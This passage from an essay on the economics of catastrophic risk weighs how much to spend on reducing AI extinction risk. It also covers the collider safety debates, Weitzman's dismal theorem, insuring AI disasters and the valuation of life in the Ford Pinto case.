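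Jones also leaves out everyone outside the United States. Suppose Americans paid for the whole programme and valued the lives of the other 7.9 billion people at just $1 million each. The first dollar would then buy about $1.40 of protection even at a 1 percent risk.

### Valuing a life when the risk is large

Even with matching units, we can't simply multiply the VSL by a risk this large, because the VSL is estimated from choices about much smaller risks. A 1 percent chance of death is more than 200 times the yearly death rate in British construction at the turn of the century. If someone would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the same rate implies they would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance, which is more than most people earn in a year.

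For larger risks, multiplying the VSL by the risk reduction gives sums that nobody could pay. A person might have $2 million in savings and future earnings. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 20 percent chance of death would cost all of it, and avoiding a 50 percent chance would cost $5 million. The amount people would pay for each unit of risk reduction therefore has to fall as the reduction gets larger, because they have less money left. If a company instead had to pay people to accept a risk, the price per unit would rise as the risk got larger. People's wealth would not limit what they could demand, and many would refuse any sum to accept near-certain death.

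Jones's model deals with part of this problem through the utility function. People who have already given up a lot of consumption miss the next dollar more. In the model, the satisfaction from one more dollar is proportional to *1/c²*, where *c* is consumption, so someone who spends 15.8 percent of income on protection values that dollar 41 percent more than someone who spends nothing. This lowers the effective VSL from $10 million to about $7.1 million. At half of income, it would be $2.5 million. If the satisfaction from a dollar stayed constant, the published baseline would be 20.8 percent of income instead of 15.8 percent.

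The curve keeps anyone from spending more than they have, but its shape is an assumption. Economists can learn from wage studies how people trade money against tiny risks, but hardly anything about how people would behave after giving up a fifth of their income. Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Most people would probably pay more to prevent a disaster that would also kill their children and end their society than to avoid an equal risk to themselves alone. The typical person in the model has no such preference unless the analyst adds a value for future generations, and the size of that value is an ethical choice.

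### What the money would buy

The effectiveness of spending is the weakest input, because there are no data on how much a given amount would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. Jones assumes, as an illustration, that spending a full year's GDP would lower it by 50 percent. Lashkari puts two question marks over this step in the derivation. He also doubts the comparison with Covid, where the deaths were plainly due to the disease and the costs of prevention were well defined. People who stayed at home during the pandemic also protected themselves directly, whereas someone who gives $1,000 to AI safety research gets almost none of the benefit, so people's behaviour in 2020 is poor evidence of what they would pay to reduce AI risk.

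The assumed shape of the curve also matters for small budgets. If spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, removes half of the removable risk, then the first $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 9 million. If we value the lives of about 340 million Americans at $10 million each, that $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance by at least 1 in 3.4 million. It would need to be only about two and a half times as effective as the model assumes. Nobody knows its true effect to within a factor of two and a half, or probably even a factor of 100, and the best projects could easily be much more productive than the average over $31 trillion. A government could reasonably begin with a few billion dollars and see what researchers achieved, without first settling whether 8 percent of GDP was too much.

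The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, raised a more basic difficulty. He wrote that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. He also reported that the economist Judy Chevalier had inferred a different price, about $750,000 a life, from what society spends on the danger of asteroid impacts. With her figure, the 1.8 percent falls to about 0.14 percent. But spending on asteroids is weak evidence of what people want. Legislators decide it with little public attention, and it may be low simply because looking for asteroids is cheap.

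If slowing down is the main safeguard, its cost is the growth that people forgo. Lashkari similarly questions whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. In an optimistic forecast in *One Quadrillion Dollars*, Wolfers and Vanek Smith (2026) suppose that AI permanently raises American productivity by 50 percent, which is worth $15 trillion a year. Delaying the whole gain by a year would then cost roughly $15 trillion. At $10 million a life, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.44 percentage points, which is nearly half of a 1 percent risk but only a small part of a 10 percent risk.

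The risk is also hard to estimate. Lashkari lists several biases that could distort surveys of AI researchers, including overconfidence and how questions are framed. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who complained that many of the questions take the perspective of people already worried about extinction. But uncertainty about the probability does not necessarily favour spending less. In one model Lashkari suggests, people plan for the worst probability they consider plausible, so they would spend more than a calculation based on the average would recommend. Jones treats extinction as a single event with a known probability, so his results do not depend on a fat tail, in which increasingly large and unlikely losses dominate the average.

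The argument reached a wider audience in September 2026 with the economist Justin Wolfers's essay *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, which discussed AI safety in terms of costs, benefits and utility functions. His follow-up, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers, 2026), responded to the worry that guardrails would endanger the enormous investment in AI. Wolfers argued that Americans should be more comfortable with losing that investment. It amounts to a year or two of GDP growth, whereas he would measure the possible gains and losses from powerful AI in quadrillions or quintillions of dollars.

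He is right that investors' losses are small by comparison, and they are a bad reason to reject a safeguard that works. But a slowdown would also cost quadrillions, as he says himself, because it would postpone longer lives and much higher incomes. The size of the stakes also isn't enough to determine how much to spend. That requires an estimate of how much a safeguard would reduce the risk, because an ineffective one wastes money even when human survival is at stake.

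### A fixed sacrifice instead of a price

A regulator who doubts every estimate of the value of life could instead decide how much the public should give up, then look for the safest way to use that amount. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes this approach in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The paper models a single AI developer during an 18-month "takeoff", in which its systems go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The developer starts with 50 percent of its computing power devoted to making its models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers.

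The regulator, which puts no price on a life in this calculation, wants the lowest possible chance that humans permanently lose control of AI, subject to two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about 2.1 months' worth. No advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the developer.

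Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. The model adds up the danger over the takeoff into a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

If the developer carries on at full speed, the baseline probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, cuts this to 51 percent. In a milder version, the probability falls from 25 to 14 percent. *H* falls by about half in both cases. Early spending works better because what the research finds protects people for more of the dangerous period.

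The sacrifice is easiest to follow under a simpler rule that keeps each share of computing power constant. Gan assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of the computing power behind them. Customers who give up 11.5 percent of the value therefore keep 0.885², or 78 percent, of their computing power. Their share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, and the share for safety research rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. Nearly tripling the computing power for safety speeds up learning by only about 36 percent, partly because half of the learning in the model needs no dedicated computing power.

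The developer could also take the computing power from capability research. This gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but customers wait longer for the finished system and for the computing power that research would then free up. Customers lose less under this option only if they would receive less than 63.5 percent of all computing power once the takeoff ends, or if research uses more than about 64 percent before then. According to Gans, Anthropic's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, customers would lose less from the slowdown, which Gans considers unrealistic.

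Gan's model rests on no better evidence about effectiveness than Jones's. Gan takes the 75 percent initial risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan says these numbers "are not estimates". The model can still compare ways of using a given sacrifice, and it ranks the two sources of computing power the same way whether the initial risk is 75 or 25 percent.

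Fixing the sacrifice also puts an implicit price on a life. Suppose, for illustration, customers value the developer's services at $100 billion a year, so 2.1 months of them are worth $17.5 billion. Giving them up to lower the risk of extinction from 25 to 14 percent would prevent about 37 million expected deaths among Americans alone, at less than $500 each. A regulator who believed these figures and still refused to go beyond 11.5 percent would need to show that further cuts in services would reduce the risk very little. Otherwise the limit would put a far lower value on a life than any official figure does. A fixed sacrifice is most useful when the risk is so large that multiplying it by a VSL gives a sum nobody could pay, but someone still has to defend choosing 11.5 percent over 5 or 30.

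### From a national total to one company

Neither model can be used to work out what a company should spend on a particular product. If the best national total were 1 percent of GDP, it would not follow that every AI developer should spend 1 percent of its revenue on preventing extinction. An AI model that inspects welds adds practically nothing to the risk of extinction, so its developer should spend nothing on that risk and concentrate on making the model miss fewer cracks. The developer of a frontier model might be responsible for a large part of the risk and need to spend many times the average.

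A company can use the national calculation to value a given reduction in risk. At $10 million a life, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth about $3.4 billion to Americans. A $50 million test of whether a model can escape its controls is therefore worth its cost if it lowers that chance by about 1 in 68 million. The company still has to judge whether the test achieves that, and no experiment could measure so small a change.

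The company has a much weaker incentive to reduce the risk than the public does. Wolfers and Vanek Smith report that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and calculate that it could justify that price by capturing about 0.15 percent of the value AI creates. To its shareholders, counting only their shares, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of losing everything is worth $1.5 million, about 0.04 percent of what the same cut is worth to Americans as a whole. By comparison, a British employer bears about 5 percent of the cost of a death at work.

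Competition reduces the incentive further, since one company's restraint achieves little while its rivals carry on. According to Gilson, Jones compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He suggests that governments could tax GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and spend the money on safety research. This would pay for research that no single company has reason to fund. But a developer would pay the same tax per chip whether or not it had installed the next safeguard, so its decision about that safeguard would still depend on what regulators require and what courts would punish.

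## Particle colliders and a tiny chance of destroying everything

Jones's spending model starts from a 1 percent chance of extinction that nobody can test. Physicists had far better evidence in 1999, when they assessed whether a particle collider could destroy the world. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. The physicist Frank Wilczek had called one theoretical disaster "not plausible", but his comments brought a surge of questions from the media, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Brookhaven's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists to report on the danger.

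### The Moon as a natural test

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three dangers. The collisions might create a black hole, shift empty space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light, or produce a strangelet, a tiny lump of hypothetical "strange matter". A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it consumed the Earth. The panel found each step in that chain unlikely on theoretical grounds and saw no reason to delay the collider.

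Similar collisions also occur naturally. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei had taken place on its surface, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions planned over RHIC's ten-year life. To assess the danger of a change to empty space, they could count about 10⁴⁷ collisions throughout the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us. That put the chance of RHIC causing such a change below 2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷, or 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

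The test is weaker for strangelets. Any strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it stopped, whereas a head-on collision in a collider could leave one almost at rest. A second team, at the European laboratory CERN, therefore looked at stars. Strangelets from cosmic-ray collisions in space would end up in new stars and make them explode, so the low rate of supernovae limits how often strangelets can form. Even this limit fails if strangelets last long enough to be dangerous on Earth but decay before they reach a star.

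In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) compared the two teams' upper bounds on the risk. The last column of the table shows each bound multiplied by the world's population at the time, about 6 billion.

| Team and assumptions | Upper bound on the chance of catastrophe over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
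| Brookhaven, most favourable | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN, rapid destruction | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven, intermediate | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| CERN, destruction over a billion years | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

### Whether 120 expected deaths are acceptable

The CERN team called its bound of 1 in 50 million "safe and stringent", although it allowed for 120 expected deaths. Kent objected that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number, provided that society is not willing to gamble with lives. Nobody would have let Brookhaven run an experiment that was sure to kill 120 members of the public. The first version of the Brookhaven report had described a bound of 1 in 10,000, which allowed for 600,000 expected deaths, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After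 Kent's criticism, the panel withdrew the phrase and declined to say what risk was acceptable.

The Moon's survival shows that the risk is below some level, but Kent stresses that this upper bound is not an estimate of the risk, which may well be zero. Still, if the bound is the whole case for safety, the laboratory should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were exactly that high. Jaffe and colleagues replied, in effect, that the bound was never their whole case because they relied mainly on the laws of physics.

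Kent also compared the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste, which did not accept a yearly chance above 1 in a million of killing about five people. Applying the same limit on expected deaths to 6 billion people gives

5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

This is about two million times stricter than the CERN team's main bound, and over a thousand times stricter than the limit implied by HSE's large-accident criterion. If future generations count as well, Kent's limit is 10⁻²² a year. He accepts that such limits may be unworkable and that they leave out the benefits of research. But he thinks physicists could have lowered the bounds a great deal with more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments.

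### Posner's calculation

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, did include the collider's benefits in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. *The Big One* (Parson 2007) reviews his figures. Posner valued the collider's research at $250 million a year. Over ten years, the present value of that research exceeded the collider's $1.7 billion cost by about $400 million. He valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion and put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10 million a year. The expected loss is then $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years, enough to turn the net benefit into a net loss of $100 million.

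Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. With the CERN team's bound, the expected loss is only $10 million and the collider passes easily. With research benefits of $200 million a year, it barely covers its cost even without any risk. Anyone deciding in 1999 should also have left out the money Brookhaven had already spent on construction, and doing so would favour switching the machine on.

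The oddest input is the $600 trillion cost of a disaster. Posner counted 6 billion deaths, doubled the number to allow for future lives, and valued each at $50,000. He normally used about $2 million or more, but cut the value of a life a hundredfold for risks below 1 in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson finds none of his reasons persuasive. The cut also led Posner to value an asteroid strike that killed 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, five times as much as a rarer one that killed everybody. According to Parson, a conventional value of life would raise the cost of a collider disaster 40 to 100 times. Even at the CERN team's bound, the expected loss would then be between $400 million and $1 billion, enough to cancel the net benefit.

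Posner also used a shortcut he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, which divides what society spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the probability of disaster implied by the spending. If Brookhaven spent $1 million a year on avoiding a $600 trillion loss, it implicitly put the risk at 1 in 600 million. Someone who thinks the true risk is much higher should want to spend more. But Parson points out that the shortcut compares total spending with total loss, which doesn't show what the next safety measure would achieve. At Brookhaven the only obvious measure was not to run the experiment, so Parson doubts that a calculation would have settled the matter. He sees it as a conflict between people who value restraint and people who value the pursuit of knowledge.

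### When the safety argument is wrong

All these calculations take the physicists' probability at face value. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is a mistake when the probability is very small. A safety report estimates the chance of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

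P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of 1 in a billion. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times higher than the report calculated, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. With 8.2 billion people alive and a VSL of $10 million, the expected loss rises from $82 million to about $82 billion.

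A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if they examined them all closely, and many flawed papers would never need retracting. The CERN team's argument took around 30 steps, so if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 3 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Capable people make such errors even when a lot is at stake. American weapons designers expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

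The safety case for RHIC had a gap. If a cosmic ray had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for this bias using evidence on when planets formed, and still put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* adds that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that such machines could not make black holes.

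One reply, that the true risk could just as well be lower than calculated, works for moderate probabilities but not for a calculated risk of 1 in a billion, which can fall by at most 1 in a billion. A better reply is that disaster may be very unlikely even if the safety argument fails. Jaffe and colleagues noted that the loopholes in the cosmic-ray argument would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely, because the theoretical reasons against them would still hold. If the chance of disaster after an error is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk is only 2 in a billion. The conclusion therefore depends on the chance of disaster after an error, for which there is almost no evidence.

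*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would cause a catastrophe. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support that figure. Ord and colleagues think more highly of the structure of CERN's argument about black holes, which had three layers that would all have to be wrong for there to be any danger. First, black holes should evaporate. Second, if they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have left dangerous ones trapped in the Earth long ago. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars shows that they would grow too slowly to matter.

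An independent check can therefore be worth a lot. In the example, suppose a second team would find nine out of ten serious flaws, and the laboratory would stop if the team found one. The check would lower the risk from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10 million and prevent roughly 7,400 expected deaths, a benefit worth $74 billion.

### The dismal theorem

Ord and colleagues ask whether an estimate of one risk is reliable. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, examined a related problem, in which nobody knows how quickly probabilities fall as losses get larger. His main example is climate change, but he lists strangelets and "runaway computer systems" among the few comparable dangers. What he calls the dismal theorem rests on three assumptions:

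- An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman's examples use the same curve as Jones's model, so halving consumption makes the next dollar worth four times as much.
- Future consumption is uncertain, and people have to estimate how widely it could vary from a limited number of observations.
- Nothing they know beforehand firmly rules out a very wide variation.

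If outcomes followed a bell curve and people knew its spread, the probability of extreme losses would fall faster than the pain they caused would grow, and the expected loss would be finite. Because people don't know the spread, they have to average over many bell curves, some of them very wide. The average has a fat tail, in which probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially.

To see why the total then has no limit, let *z* measure a loss on a logarithmic scale, so that consumption falls to *e*^(−*z*) of its present level. An extra dollar is then worth *e*^(2*z*) times as much as today. The probability falls roughly as 1/*z*^*m*, where *m* is larger the more people have observed. Losses of size *z* therefore add to the total in proportion to

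e^(2z) ÷ z^m

However large *m* is, the top of this fraction eventually grows faster than the bottom, so the sum over all losses is infinite. In principle, people today should give up any amount to guarantee a little consumption in the future. The table shows the fraction for *m* = 10.

| *z* | Consumption left, as a share of today's | Weight in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.002 |
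| 10 | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 23,000 |

The weights shrink until consumption has fallen by more than 99 percent, and only then grow rapidly. For an average American, *z* = 10 means living on about $2.50 a year. The infinity comes from treating living on $2.50 a year as far better than living on a hundredth of a cent, though a person would starve on either.

Weitzman deals with this by setting a minimum level of consumption below which people die. He ties it to a number that resembles the VSL but covers the whole of civilisation, measured in multiples of consumption per person. If this number is *λ* and the chance of a fatal catastrophe is *q*, his formula for utility implies that people would pay the following share of their consumption to remove the risk:

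Share = qλ ÷ (1 + qλ)

For a 0.5 percent risk, the share is 33 percent if *λ* is 100 (about the ordinary value of a life), 83 percent if *λ* is 1,000, and 98 percent if *λ* is 10,000. Any cap makes the answer finite but heavily dependent on the cap chosen, and wage studies and surveys cannot measure what civilisation is worth. Jones's spending model avoids the infinite sum by giving extinction a fixed value, which is a cap too.

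### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered cost-benefit models of climate change, disputed the theorem's assumptions and Weitzman's use of climate data. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman answers three of Nordhaus's objections.

The first objection is that the result depends on an extreme utility function. Weitzman replied that Nordhaus uses the same function in all his own models. If the function can't be trusted for disasters, then policy advice about disasters based on those models can't be trusted either.

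Nordhaus also criticised how Weitzman had combined 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Weitzman averaged them as rival models and estimated a 5 percent chance of very high warming. Nordhaus would treat them more like repeated measurements of one quantity, which makes extreme values less likely. Weitzman answered that even a 2 percent chance would be disturbing.

Finally, Nordhaus argued that the world would be richer by the time serious warming arrived and could better afford it. Weitzman traced this argument to an assumption in Nordhaus's model that people can easily make up for a hotter planet by consuming more. With a different but equally simple formula for the damage, the optimal emissions cuts in the same kind of model are much deeper, even without uncertainty.

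Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinity, since nobody behaves as if avoiding a tiny risk were worth any sacrifice. But Weitzman's practical point holds without the infinity. An analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes because their probabilities are too vague is treating those probabilities as exactly zero, which is a stronger claim than any of the evidence supports. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the particular mathematics.

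### Several catastrophes at once

A government that applied Weitzman's figures to each risk separately would soon run out of money. People who would pay 83 percent of their consumption to remove one 0.5 percent risk can't pay 166 percent to remove two, and the formula gives 91 percent for both. Suppose preventing each disaster costs half of all consumption. Each project would pass a cost-benefit test alone, but paying for both would leave people with nothing to live on.

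The American Economic Association's *The strange economics of global disasters* (2015) introduces this problem with three possible purchases: pandemic research at $40 million a year, a $500 million telescope to look for asteroids, and $2 billion to protect power grids. Analysts usually evaluate such projects separately, but the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that the value of preventing one disaster depends on which others remain. If other disasters may make people poorer, future consumption is worth more to them, so they should pay more to avoid losing it. But each project also leaves them less to spend on the next. The best set of projects may therefore leave out some with a high ratio of benefits to costs.

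The effect matters only when the sums are large. If people would pay 0.1 percent of consumption to remove each of two risks, they would pay almost exactly 0.2 percent to remove both. A company deciding whether to add a filter can therefore ignore the effect. A government considering a long halt to AI development has to account for it, because the lost growth would also have paid for vaccines and asteroid defences, and AI itself might make some of the other disasters more or less likely.

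### A rule for when nobody knows the odds

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed an anti-catastrophe principle for cases in which regulators can't assign reliable probabilities. Under it, regulators should take special measures to prevent the worst outcome if it would be catastrophic, but choose cost-effective ones and consider the risks that precautions themselves create. It is narrower than the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against serious harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the precautionary principle already obliges states under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

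The simplest way to apply Sunstein's idea is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. At Brookhaven, the worst result of cancelling the experiment was some lost physics, so the rule would have meant cancelling it. The same would be true at a risk of 2 × 10⁻³⁶, which is a good reason to require a plausible mechanism before applying the rule. Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry, that dropping a pencil might end the world, by pointing out that without a mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to do so.

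The rule also gives little guidance when someone else would take the risk anyway. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that a delay at RHIC could have benefited its competitor CERN, which was planning similar experiments. If an AI developer has a less careful rival, extinction is the worst outcome whether the developer pauses or continues, so it has to go back to comparing probabilities. The rule suits a government or group of governments that can stop everyone.

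### AI without a natural test

The physicists' best evidence has no equivalent in AI. Particle collisions have occurred naturally on the Moon 10²⁸ times, but no natural process has released an artificial system more capable than the people who made it. Experience with existing models helps only if the next one is similar. If 100 comparable models had been released without a catastrophe, Koopman's reasoning about deaths involving driverless cars would give 95 percent confidence only that the risk was below about 3 percent per release. Showing that the risk was below 1 in a million would take about three million releases without a catastrophe. The problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found also applies, since people can only observe a history in which they have survived.

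AI researchers' median estimate of the risk from AI, by contrast, is 5 or 10 percent, which is millions of times higher than the CERN team's main bound. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses this difference to answer the complaint that enormous stakes can make any far-fetched story seem worth acting on. On the lack of hard data, it argues that risk managers routinely have to rely on experts' rough judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is right, but a survey of opinion is still not a measurement, even when no better evidence exists.

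The correction for flawed arguments matters a great deal when a developer claims that its model is extremely safe, but much less when the estimated risk is already high. Ord and colleagues note that it might change a 10 percent risk to 10.001 percent. Suppose instead that a company's safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million. In a young field with no settled theory, such an argument might have a 1 in 100 chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed might also be 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times what the company calculated. When a company claims such a low risk, a regulator should pay less attention to the number than to whether outsiders have tried to break the argument and whether a second safeguard would still work if the first failed.

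### Asking insurers to price an AI disaster

Nobody can estimate the probability of an event they haven't thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can yet list what might go wrong with AI, and that analysts tend to expect only kinds of disaster they have already seen. They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently of that group, estimate each scenario's probability and cost.

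In August, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) turned this into a policy proposal in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. They want the US government to copy an exercise from its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which shares extreme losses with private insurers. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers must work out what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. At least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

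An AI version would cost little compared with the losses it might prevent. If a scenario would cost $240 billion, spending $7 million a year is worthwhile if it leads to precautions that cut the yearly chance of the event by about 1 in 34,000. Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI disaster could be global and set off other disasters, which would make it harder to model than a bomb. But they argue that the damage would often take familiar forms, such as an epidemic or a failure of computer networks, and that in 2001 many people thought terrorism was uninsurable.

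They also expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears. The terrorism exercise can't do much of that, because insurers estimate only how much a given attack would cost, not how likely it is. A frightening but nearly impossible scenario would produce as large a figure as a likely one. The AI version should therefore also ask for probabilities, as *Dark Speculation* suggests, and publish the range of answers. If insurers' estimates differed a thousandfold, regulators would learn how little anyone knew, which an average would hide.

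Insured losses also don't measure a disaster's full harm to society. For a scenario involving a radioactive bomb in Atlanta, the Treasury told insurers to count only medical expenses when they estimated injury claims from workers. A regulator would have to add the value of the lives lost, which in a severe epidemic could be most of the total. Companies might not respond to the results either. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still puts a price on poor security without doing much to improve it.

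Insurance is useless against extinction because no one would be left to make or pay a claim. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure AI disasters and charge developers according to their risk, but acknowledges that even governments are "judgment-proof" against existential risks, meaning that nobody could make them pay for the damage. A charge for existential risk would have to be based on an estimate like Jones's or Posner's, with no record of claims to correct it.

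## The Ford Pinto and how juries treat a company that prices a life

Insurers put prices on deaths and injuries as a routine part of their business. A manufacturer that does the same for its own customers may have to defend the sum in front of a jury. The best-known example is a memo that two Ford engineers wrote in 1973 about fires from leaking fuel. They considered an $11 change that would keep fuel from leaking when a vehicle rolled over. Across 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, they expected it to prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the calculation:

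Benefit = (180 × $200,000) + (180 × $67,000) + (2,100 × $700) ≈ $49.5 million

Cost = 12.5 million × $11 = $137.5 million

At these prices, the change cost nearly three times what it was worth. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) publicized Ford's arithmetic in a story about the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. According to the magazine, Ford waited eight years to make cheap improvements because its cost-benefit analysis showed they would not be profitable.

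### The verdict and the popular story

In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway. A car that had braked to about 30 miles an hour hit it from behind, and the Pinto burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe disfigurement. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million.

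*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (Tamura, 1981) upheld that result on appeal. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could fail at about 20 miles an hour. Ford could have protected the tank in a collision like this one for $15.30 a car by adding a stronger rear structure, a smoother axle, a better bumper and more space to absorb a crash. The court found evidence that Ford had put off the repairs after "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

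The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected much of the popular story in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. Ford had prepared the memo for the road safety regulator, NHTSA, to argue against a proposed rule. The memo concerned rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered vehicles from every American manufacturer. The $200,000 was NHTSA's figure, of which about $173,000 was for lost productivity and only $10,000 for pain and suffering. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) traces the number to typical court awards instead, but those also consist mainly of lost income. According to Schwartz, the trial judge refused to admit the memo as evidence for punitive damages. Schwartz also found that the Pinto's overall death rate was ordinary for a small car, though its record in fatal rear-end fires was worse than average.

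The memo can't explain Gray's death, because the engineers wrote it a year after the crash. But Schwartz's correction does not clear Ford. The jury saw a different report, from April 1971, which set out how much Ford would save by delaying even minimal repairs to its fuel systems. Managers discussed that report six months before Ford built Gray's car.

### The same sum with a higher price

People who object to the memo may object to putting any price on a life, or only to a price as low as $200,000. Redoing the calculation with today's value of a statistical life (VSL) helps separate the two objections. US consumer prices have risen about 7.25-fold since 1973, so the memo's benefits and costs must both be scaled up by that factor before today's VSL replaces Ford's figure.

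| | Ford's memo, 1973 dollars | Ford's memo, 2025 dollars | With a VSL of $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 deaths | $36 million | $261 million | $2,556 million |
| 180 serious burns | $12.1 million | $87 million | $87 million |
| 2,100 vehicles | $1.5 million | $11 million | $11 million |
| Total benefit | $49.5 million | $359 million | $2,654 million |
| Cost | $137.5 million | $997 million | $997 million |

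With the official American value, the change is worth nearly three times its cost, and Ford should have made it. Comparing today's VSL with the 1973 cost without adjusting for inflation would make the change look worth almost 19 times its cost. The change is worth making if a life is valued at more than about $5 million. Americans were poorer in 1973, but if the VSL had grown in step with GDP per person since then, it would have been about $6 million in today's money, which is still enough to justify the change. HSE's figure for a death at work, about $3 million, is too low to justify it, but an inspector who applied a disproportion factor of 2 to that figure would still require the change.

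The engineers also assumed that the $11 modification would prevent all 180 deaths. At today's VSL, its benefits cover its cost only if it prevents at least 38 percent of the harm. That share is hard to determine, as evaluations of the federal fuel-system standard show. An early evaluation estimated that the standard prevented 400 deaths a year, at $8.50 a car. A later one found fewer fires in car crashes but no effect on deaths.

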